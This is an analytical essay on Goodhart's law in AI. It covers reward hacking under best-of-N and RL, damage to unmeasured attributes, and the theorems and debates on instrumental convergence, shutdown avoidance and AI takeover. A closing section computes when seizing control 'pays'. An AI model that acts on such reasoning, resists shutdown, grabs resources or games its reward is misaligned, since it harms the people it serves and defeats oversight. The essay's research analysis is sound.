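Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out where further optimisation of general-purpose AI starts to harm the goal. Developers want this AI to satisfy human preferences, which nobody can write down as a formula. Without a formula, nobody can work out how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed, and that distribution determines where the harm starts. They conclude that AI development needs a principled limit on optimisation.

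Their conclusion about the breaking point is mostly right, but their reason for it is too weak. People can often judge a single case without a formula for what they want. A call-centre manager can't define a solved problem mathematically, but can listen to 200 recordings and count the calls in which the problem was solved. A sample like that gives a direct estimate of how the discrepancy behaves, at least for ordinary calls.

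The more serious obstacle is that every sample is finite. Gui and colleagues show that choosing the best of N options tests roughly the top 1/N of the metric's range and reveals almost nothing about what lies above. Suppose two metrics agree on everything except the top millionth of options. After a best-of-1,000 selection, their average results differ by at most 0.1% of the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes. After a best-of-ten-million selection, one metric might produce an excellent result and the other a useless one. A test on a thousand options would almost certainly fail to tell the metrics apart, even if the tester knew the true value of every option in it.

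Nor does a small error in the estimates lead to a small error in the breaking point. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers spread wider. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

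n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, the breaking point comes at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it comes at seven samples, and if they differ by 0.2, at about 270,000. An error of 0.05 in estimating the difference between the standard deviations can therefore change the predicted breaking point by a factor of 90.

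The prospects are much better within the range that somebody has tested. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, performance on the true goal changes direction at most once as optimisation pressure rises. Under those conditions, if it has risen and then starts to fall, it won't recover, so the right policy is to stop at the first decline. But the decline can be hard to notice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of reward hacking in training runs partly by the gap between a biased score and a clean one. This was possible only because the experimenters had added the bias themselves and so had a clean score for comparison.

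Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using published sets of 32 answers per question whose correctness was already known. On half of the data, they checked whether the answers the reward model scored highest were worse than average. If so, they capped N, the number of answers to choose from, and tested the cap on the other half. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. In those six, the cap raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32. An audit like this can find a breaking point below 32, but it can't show that the other 59 combinations would be safe at 3,000.

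### Is strong Goodhart the default?

Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They say avoiding it requires the discrepancy between the metric and the goal to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely when the metric leaves so much unconstrained.

That condition is stricter than the theorems require. In the table of three metrics, the goal can't exceed 1, so it has no tail, and normal and exponential errors both have thicker tails than the goal. Yet the goal never falls in either error's column. With independent errors, harm requires an error tail that is both heavy in absolute terms and heavier than the goal's. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They also argue that developers can't know which case they are in, but this uncertainty isn't a reason to expect the harmful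 case in particular.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give better reasons to worry about heavy tails. They point out that feedback loops often produce power laws, and that a deployed algorithm that influences its users is part of such a loop. They also consider metrics that have a low upper limit. If a rating stops at five stars, the discrepancy between the rating and the goal can be huge only when the goal's value is very low, and this kind of dependence can take the goal below the average. They call this line of thought speculative.

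The direct evidence so far suggests that further optimisation does not generally do harm at ordinary pressures. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, though they expect that future sources of reward could be different. In Gui and colleagues' audit, 59 of 65 combinations showed no problem among the top scorers. Both results come from limited tests on particular reward models, so they provide little evidence about extreme pressures.

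*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest case for harm as the default, and its argument doesn't rely on tails. The paper compares two robots. One is untrained and acts at random, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it will rearrange the world to suit that reward, and most arrangements of the world are bad for people. To keep a very capable optimiser out of those bad arrangements, a metric therefore needs to carry enough information about what people want.

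Their main theorem puts a lower bound on that information. The bound is the product of two quantities, the first of which grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

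The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose maximising an arbitrary reward achieves about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is ideal, anything above 0.5 is safe, and no particular outcome is attainable with probability above one in a billion. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of information about human preferences but not an absurd amount. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or harder to attain than this.

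The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. In real preferences, similar outcomes tend to have similar values. Someone who dislikes one kind of blackout, for example, will dislike most kinds. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters, with the same value throughout each cluster. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Their conclusion depends mainly on how far a capable system can generalise from the preferences it has seen.

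Their argument makes a return to the average less reassuring. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the average is taken over a fixed pool of options, and if those are ordinary job applicants or business plans, a random one is usually tolerable. But a very capable optimiser can reach outcomes that no ordinary plan would produce. If most of those are disastrous, optimising a metric that has become uninformative will do far more damage than choosing at random among ordinary plans. Even in this model, though, moderate optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that however little information a designer can convey, some metric and some level of optimisation will do better than no optimisation, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

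## What happens to the things a metric leaves out?

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do damage when what it measures competes with something unmeasured for the same time, money or attention. Optimising the metric then draws those resources away from whatever it omits.

### A hundred hours

Suppose a call-centre team has 100 hours a week to split between answering calls (a hours), which the firm measures, and fixing the faults that make people call (b hours), which it does not measure. Each kind of work produces value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so every extra hour adds less than the one before. The week's true value is √a + √b, and the firm's metric records √a without error.

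| Hours on a | Hours on b | Metric (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If the team starts with 20 hours on a and 80 on b, pushing on the metric helps at first. Moving one hour from b to a raises the value of a by about 0.11 and lowers the value of b by about 0.06. At 50/50 the gain and the loss are equal, and at 90/10 the next hour adds about 0.05 to a's value and takes about 0.16 from b's. Beyond 80 hours on a, the team is worse off than it was at the start.

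A stopping rule would have to end the push at 50 hours, when the metric is 7.07, but the metric rises smoothly past that point to 10. The right stopping point also depends on how much b is worth. If b were worth twice as much, making the true value √a + 2√b, the best split would be 20/80 and the push would do harm from the first hour. If b were worth half as much, the best split would be 80/20. The metric would give the same readings in all three cases, so the firm cannot choose the stopping point without learning something about b.

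### The theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes draw on a limited resource, so they cannot all increase without limit. The person gives a robot a metric that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot changes the world step by step to get the highest score it can. Each attribute has a minimum value.

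Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a measured attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because some attributes are still acceptable at their lowest level.

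Under the second theorem, the loss is severe when moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. If this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the metric brings the person down to that level or below it, provided the floor is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the metric includes and however the robot optimises. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete metric that a robot could push to its limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

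The compactness condition is easier to judge using *sensitivity*, the paper's term for the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. The 0.11 and 0.06 in the hundred-hours example are sensitivities. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This reasonably describes many things people want.

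The requirement of a very low floor is harder to meet. Hours spent on b cannot fall below zero, so true value in the hundred-hours example falls no further than 10. The paper's own example, a content recommender that trades off ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, has a similar limit. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. The highest attainable utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the recommender maximises only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, those two end at 7.07 each, the others end at zero, and utility is 14.14, which is a substantial but limited loss. Unlimited loss requires an attribute whose absence is ruinous. If the true value of the team's week were log a + log b, for example, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

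*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a weaker result for language models: behaviour that is optimal for an incomplete reward is strictly suboptimal for the complete one. Suboptimal behaviour can still be an improvement. For example, a 70/30 split is worth 13.84, which is less than the best split is worth but more than the team had at 20/80.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the general pattern some years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

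The word "often" matters in Russell's claim because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its score, such as the colour of the call centre's walls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say "always" because every attribute in their model uses up the shared resource. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* also objects that Russell's claim is less obvious when the objective is an ordinary value instead of a maximum. An AI maximising widget production would benefit from controlling the whole industry, whereas one with a target of 15 widgets could simply make them. However, the post then argues that uncertainty about output could still give the second AI a reason to seek control.

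### Freezing the omitted attributes, or changing the metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies from their model and then combine them. One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the metric omits. If the metric reflects how the person values the measured attributes, every gain in the metric is then a gain in utility. But in the hundred-hours example, this rule would prevent all improvement, because keeping b at 80 hours leaves no hours to move to a. The rule is more useful when several measured attributes can be traded against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge how hard it is to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

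The other remedy is to let the person revise the metric, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case even this fails, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next review. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and takes from omitted attributes only to increase measured ones. Under that assumption, a person who puts the most sensitive attributes in the metric will certainly benefit from small changes. In the hundred-hours example, that means rewarding *a* when the split is 20/80, checking often, and stopping near 50/50. This works only if the robot changes things slowly relative to how often the person checks, and does not interfere with the checks.

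The combination reaches the best attainable state. At each review, the person lets the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, and freezes the rest. In the recommender example, this moves resources from the largest attribute to the smallest until all four equal 5.

Any remedy that relies on reviews assumes that the person can see the state of the world and knows the sensitivities. The model restricts what the person can put into the metric, but not what they know. A firm that doesn't know what is happening to b would learn little from reviewing the metric every week. It would need to examine b itself at least occasionally, for example by checking a sample of the faults customers report.

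### The same problem with employees

Economists had reached a similar result thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One case that motivated their model was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

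Their starkest example is a contractor renovating a house. The client can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided, so under a fixed price the contractor is willing to divide them as the client wishes. But any bonus for speed makes time spent on speed more rewarding than time spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. If the job is worthless without care, the client should offer no bonus for speed.

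This all-or-nothing response depends on the two kinds of effort being perfectly interchangeable for the contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. When there is no measurement error, or the employee does not mind risk, it reduces to:

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the employee's cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of adding effort to the unmeasured task rises as the employee does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

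Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer. If each unit the employee adds to the measured task takes half a unit away from the unmeasured one, the best bonus is 0.5. If it takes away a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. If each added unit instead makes the unmeasured task easier, so that the employee also puts half a unit more into it, the best bonus is 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that employers group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong bonuses, and put the rest into another. If one call-centre worker has 50 hours for *a* and another has 50 hours for *b*, a bonus for the first worker cannot take hours from *b*. But some tasks cannot be separated this way. For example, someone who makes machine parts can always work faster by taking less care.

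The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is consistent with their model but does not establish it. Anderson and Schmittlein found that among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. This makes sense if employees on weak commissions are more willing to spend time on customer goodwill. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer another explanation, that an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling other firms' products.

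### When the omitted work keeps some of its hours

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, the employee is somewhat willing to do unmeasured work. To include this willingness in the hundred-hours example, suppose that whoever divides the hours maximises √a + k√b, where k is the weight given to b, while the true value remains √a + √b.

| Weight on b (k) | Hours on a / b | True value |
|---|---|---|
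| 0 | 100 / 0 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 99 / 1 | 10.95 |
| 1/3 | 90 / 10 | 12.65 |
| 1/2 | 80 / 20 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 14.14 |

One reason b may keep some weight is that it contributes to the measured output. If fixing faults prevents software crashes that slow down the people answering calls, a manager who cares only about calls will still protect some of that work. This requires fixing faults to help people answer calls. It is not enough for the goal to depend on both. If customers needed both, so that the true value were √(ab), neglecting b would be much worse, but a manager who maximised a would have no more reason to avoid it.

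Ownership also rewards looking after the parts of a business that sales figures leave out. A franchisee who owns a restaurant benefits from its long-term value as well as this month's sales, so they can safely have a strong incentive to sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit bonus.

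The metric may also include b, but at the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that a metric can reward every attribute people care about and still be catastrophic if it trades them off at the wrong rates. The possible damage depends on the worst outcome an optimiser could choose from which the attributes cannot all be improved at once. In the hundred-hours example, the outcomes that meet this condition are the splits that use all 100 hours. The worst of them is worth 10, so no error in the weights can leave the team with less than 10.

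An AI system may also absorb some of its developer's goal during training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to this case. A number between 0 and 1, λ, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and the developer's goal accounts for the rest. If the evaluation rewards *a* at its true worth, *k* equals 1 − λ, so a system driven equally by the evaluation and the goal settles at 80/20. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort into an unmeasured quality than the developer would choose, unless the developer would choose none.

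Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact creates another quality to check. By their count, 10 tools could involve 55 qualities and 100 tools could involve 5,050. If developers' evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of qualities, the share they check shrinks towards zero. This growth is plausible, but a single test of the finished work may check many interactions at once.

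Their further claim, that distortion must increase as the evaluation covers fewer qualities, does not follow from the model. Suppose all qualities are equally important, effort has square-root returns and λ is 0.5. The system then loses about 5% of the best attainable value when the evaluation covers half the qualities, but only about 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. Because so little of the work is measured, the system divides most of its effort as the developer would, much like the contractor on a fixed price. This holds only for a system that has absorbed some of the developer's goal. A system driven entirely by the evaluation would neglect the other 99 qualities.

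### Floors and spare hours

A law or a contract can set a minimum for unmeasured work. If the call-centre team must spend at least 10 hours on b, maximising a leads to a 90/10 split, which is still worse than the starting point. With a minimum of 20 hours the team ends level with its starting point, and with 30 hours it ends ahead, at 13.84. A high enough minimum therefore removes the guarantee of loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but the optimiser still gives b no more than that minimum.

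Enforcing a floor on b takes less information than measuring b in full, since an inspector only has to tell whether b is above the floor. Complaints can reveal some shortfalls, but only if the people who lose out notice the loss and know whom to blame. A customer who waits an hour on the phone will complain about the wait, but few customers would know that the team had stopped fixing the fault that made them call.

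Neglect can also take longer to appear when the resource is not scarce. Suppose the team spends 20 hours on a and 60 on b, and has 20 hours to spare. It can use the spare hours first to increase a, raising the true value from 12.22 to 14.07 without taking time from b. But without a stopping criterion, the team keeps increasing a after the spare hours run out, and takes the next hours from b. It could avoid that by bringing in hours from elsewhere. With 160 hours in total, it could spend 80 on each kind of work, for a true value of 17.89, although whoever supplied the extra 60 hours would have to do without them.

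## Does an optimiser with no stopping rule tend to take over its surroundings?

A call-centre team that has used up its spare hours can borrow some from another department, and a metric with no stopping criterion gives it no reason to return them. Some researchers argue that AI systems would do this on a much larger scale, and that a capable enough machine with almost any aim would take resources and control from everyone else. The incentive is real, but it leads to encroachment only where taking more is easy and nobody can prevent it.

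### The premises

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently, unless these drives were "explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's organisation, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to stop it, because stopping would prevent it from playing, and it would have a reason to break into other computers and use them for chess. The organisation's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that if others hold the resources, such systems will have a motive to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

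*Instrumental convergence* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the general idea that agents with very different final aims would find the same means useful. His list of such means is close to Omohundro's. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that values only the number of paperclips. Without any hostility to people, it converts everything within reach into paperclips because that produces more of them than leaving things as they are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the example to a paper Bostrom published in 2003.

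The step from a harmless aim to encroachment needs five premises:

1. No amount fully meets the aim. A paperclip maximiser can always use another paperclip, but an errand has an end. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources would delay the milk.
2. More resources help. This is true of most aims, though LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as the aim of using as few resources as possible.
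3. Resources are transferable. The electricity that runs a hospital can also run a paperclip factory.
4. Expansion is cheap, in the sense that the agent gives up less of what it values than it gains.
5. Nothing stronger resists.

The first three premises explain why an agent would have a use for what other people own. They don't show that the agent would do better by taking it, which depends on the effort and resources needed and how much resistance the agent would meet.

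### How cost can stop an optimiser that has no stopping criterion

Suppose an agent gains √a from a units of some resource and pays p for each unit. The gain has no maximum, so the agent could always use more. Its net gain is √a − pa, and one more unit adds about 1/(2√a) to the gain. The agent therefore stops when that addition has fallen to p:

a = 1/(4p²)

| Price per unit (p) | Units taken (a) | Total paid |
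|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250 |

At a price of 0.05, the agent leaves the 101st unit alone because that unit would cost slightly more than the value it would add. The cost makes the agent stop, even though nobody wrote a stopping rule. But the stopping point depends on the price. If the price falls by a factor of five, to 0.01, the agent takes 25 times as much, although its aim hasn't changed. If its surroundings contain only 1,000 units, it takes all of them once the price drops below about 0.016.

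Cost also restrains an optimiser only if the optimiser has to pay it. Suppose the landowner who sells groundwater gains √a from pumping a units, and each unit costs him 0.01 in electricity and his neighbours 0.04 in lost water. He stops at 2,500 units, but he would stop at 100 if he also had to pay for his neighbours' losses.

The example depends on diminishing returns, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have, because every paperclip counts as much toward its goal as the last. However much steel it already has, it will stop acquiring more only when getting another tonne means giving up at least as many paperclips as the tonne would yield.

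Rising costs also make the stopping point more stable. Suppose the agent with diminishing returns pays 0.0005 for its first unit, 0.001 for its second, 0.0015 for its third and so on, so that the hundredth costs 0.05. It still stops at 100 units. But if every unit becomes five times cheaper, it stops at about 292 units, compared with 2,500 if all units cost the same. Costs could rise in this way if owners sell their least valuable property first, or if rivals fight harder as they lose more.

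### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

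They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, when nobody knows which reward function it will have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

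Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it must stay forever in whichever room it chooses. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

The first theorem generalises this example. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after some relabelling of states, then the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Here, "most" means that if any set of rewards is reassigned among the states in every possible way, the first state has more power under at least as many of the reassignments as the second does.

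Similarly, under the second theorem, an action that preserves more options is optimal for most reward functions. If the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, it should shut down only when shutdown has the highest of the four rewards. This is true in a quarter of the reassignments, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other three quarters. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves the same three-quarters figure in a toy environment. The paper also suggests that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one in a million reward functions.

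These theorems concern agents that already choose the best actions for their reward function. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that optimal policies are a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", and a later chapter extends the theory to learned policies. The second theorem also requires that no other action would let the agent reach the states in question, so it suits irreversible choices such as shutdown better than everyday ones.

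Neither theorem shows that an agent will take things from other people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, for agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present. Turner has also qualified some of his early results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that a relationship he had shown between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

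### Is power useful for most aims?

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, the 101st unit in the cost example is useful, but the agent doesn't pursue it. People who argue that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources tend to show that the resources would be useful and then conclude that the AI would pursue them.

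Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligent agent than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's desires. An agent devoted to calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to seize more computers. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't settle what an agent minds giving up. But for any particular aim, greater ability often reduces how much the agent has to give up. An agent that can seize the computers in a second loses far fewer digits than one that needs a year, so the defenders' reply works for agents that care only about results.

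Gallow then tests instrumental convergence on an agent with random desires. He assigns each possible world a desirability independently of the others. For any two options, such an agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is to gather resources and the second is to do nothing. However, Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its current desires and options that allow more choices later.

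Gallow illustrates the bias towards later choices with an agent that can, each day, take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it waits on the first day. With a hundred prizes, the chance is 99%.

An agent that prefers more choices may not prefer to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. A random agent usually plays, because playing leads to more possible choices. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve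 its goals. This matters because an operator who can change an agent's aim has a way to stop its encroachment.

Gallow's model yields even odds because it assumes that each world's desirability is independent of the others'. With ordinary aims, the desirabilities of different worlds are related. A paperclip maximiser ranks worlds only by how many paperclips they contain, so knowing that it prefers two billion paperclips to one billion lets us predict most of its other preferences. Steel and electricity would help it in a very wide range of situations. Random desires almost never have this kind of pattern, so we can infer little from Gallow's result about agents whose desires do.

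Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random aims is more likely to choose it than the other. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. If a position would let the agent do better than another would, whatever it wanted, any agent with preferences will choose it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

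That willingness to take risks helps answer one of Gallow's objections. He argues that if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles are useful if one gives up nothing to get them. But few agents would accept a risk for birthday candles, whereas Tarsney proves that every agent with preferences would accept some risk for this kind of power.

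However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown aims will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which lets it rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Ranking either position as more powerful would therefore predict one of these choices wrongly.

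Resources such as money, energy and computing power are probably useful for most aims an agent pursues in the outside world. People disagree mostly about how much an agent would sacrifice to get them, which depends on the aim.

### Do trained systems have such aims?

Developers train an AI system rather than picking its aims at random, and the training may make some aims much more likely than others. The philosopher David Thorstad bases his criticism of power-seeking theorems on this point. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he presents three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues.

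He distinguishes three claims of increasing strength: that power would help an agent achieve its aims, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and very few want to rule the world. Most people have other values that limit what they will do for money. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would lack such values or give them too little weight.

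His first objection is that the theorems don't address this strongest claim. They show that many agents would avoid shutdown, which helps explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but they don't show that an AI would try. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with good aims, since an agent that wants to save whales will save more of them if it has more options.

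In his second objection, he supposes that the designers in the hallway example replace shutdown with Dreamland, a set of ten connected states that the robot can move between but never leave. In each state the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. There are now thirteen rewards to reassign, and the highest falls in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now choose Dreamland.

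If that is right, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would realise that the ten states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails for the same reason.

Dreamland is a strong objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's chess robot. The robot has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it can't play chess in either. That reason comes from what the robot values, so the argument needs evidence about what real systems value.

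Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an actual agent from what it would do if its rewards were reassigned. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the possible reassignments would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI with a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity to learn values.

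An earlier system that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this system was very simple, and that a language model can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons.

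A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about behaviour. A system may describe the right action and still take a different one during a long task if that earns a higher score. Thorstad's stronger argument is that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the kind of misalignment that the catastrophe argument requires. But the behaviour of systems that can't yet take over anything reveals little about what they would do if they could.

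Maier and colleagues argue that training itself would favour power-seeking. When developers optimise a system hard, they favour whatever gives it more ways to reach a high score, which may include staying in operation and becoming more capable. Human controls remove some of those ways, so training would also favour resisting the controls. Unlike the theorems, this argument doesn't depend on counting possible aims, but it does depend on resistance having raised scores during training. Whether it did depends on what the system could do during training and whether anyone penalised resistance. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably specify a penalty that would prevent it. That is a good reason to doubt any guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that the system will seek power. They also assume instrumental convergence, so their argument can't establish it.

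The critics show that nobody has proved catastrophe to be the default outcome, but a much smaller probability could still justify precautions. Gallow points out that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely overall. He also proves that, with random desires, each of four available options has at least a 12.5% chance of being chosen. If one of those options were to seize control from humanity, that chance would be alarming. However, the same minimum applies to the other three options, even if they are harmless, so it reflects the assumption of random desires more than anything about AI. Estimating the real probability requires evidence about the aims that training produces.

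### Does seeking power pay when others can resist?

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of achieving its aim if it leaves other people alone, a 95% chance if it gains control over them, and no chance if it tries to gain control and fails. Trying is worthwhile if its probability of success, q, satisfies:

q × 0.95 > 0.20

The agent should try to take over if it has more than about a 21% chance of success. If it already has a 90% chance of achieving its aim peacefully, it should try only if it is about 95% sure of success. An agent that is doing well under existing arrangements therefore has much less reason to upset them.

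Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion. For every agent that maximises expected utility, absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict very little in a world with many capable agents, where even the strongest can't hope to dominate and trying is dangerous.

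Conflict also uses up resources that the agent could have used to pursue its aim. In the summary of a talk on cooperation, Self-Aware Systems (2009) suggests that agents in conflict would make themselves so complicated that their rivals would waste resources trying to understand them. Because setting a hard problem is easier than solving one, some weaker agents might be able to coexist with stronger ones. This argument assumes that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, which computer scientists have not proved. It also assumes that the stronger agent needs to understand the weaker one, when it might be able to destroy the weaker agent without doing so.

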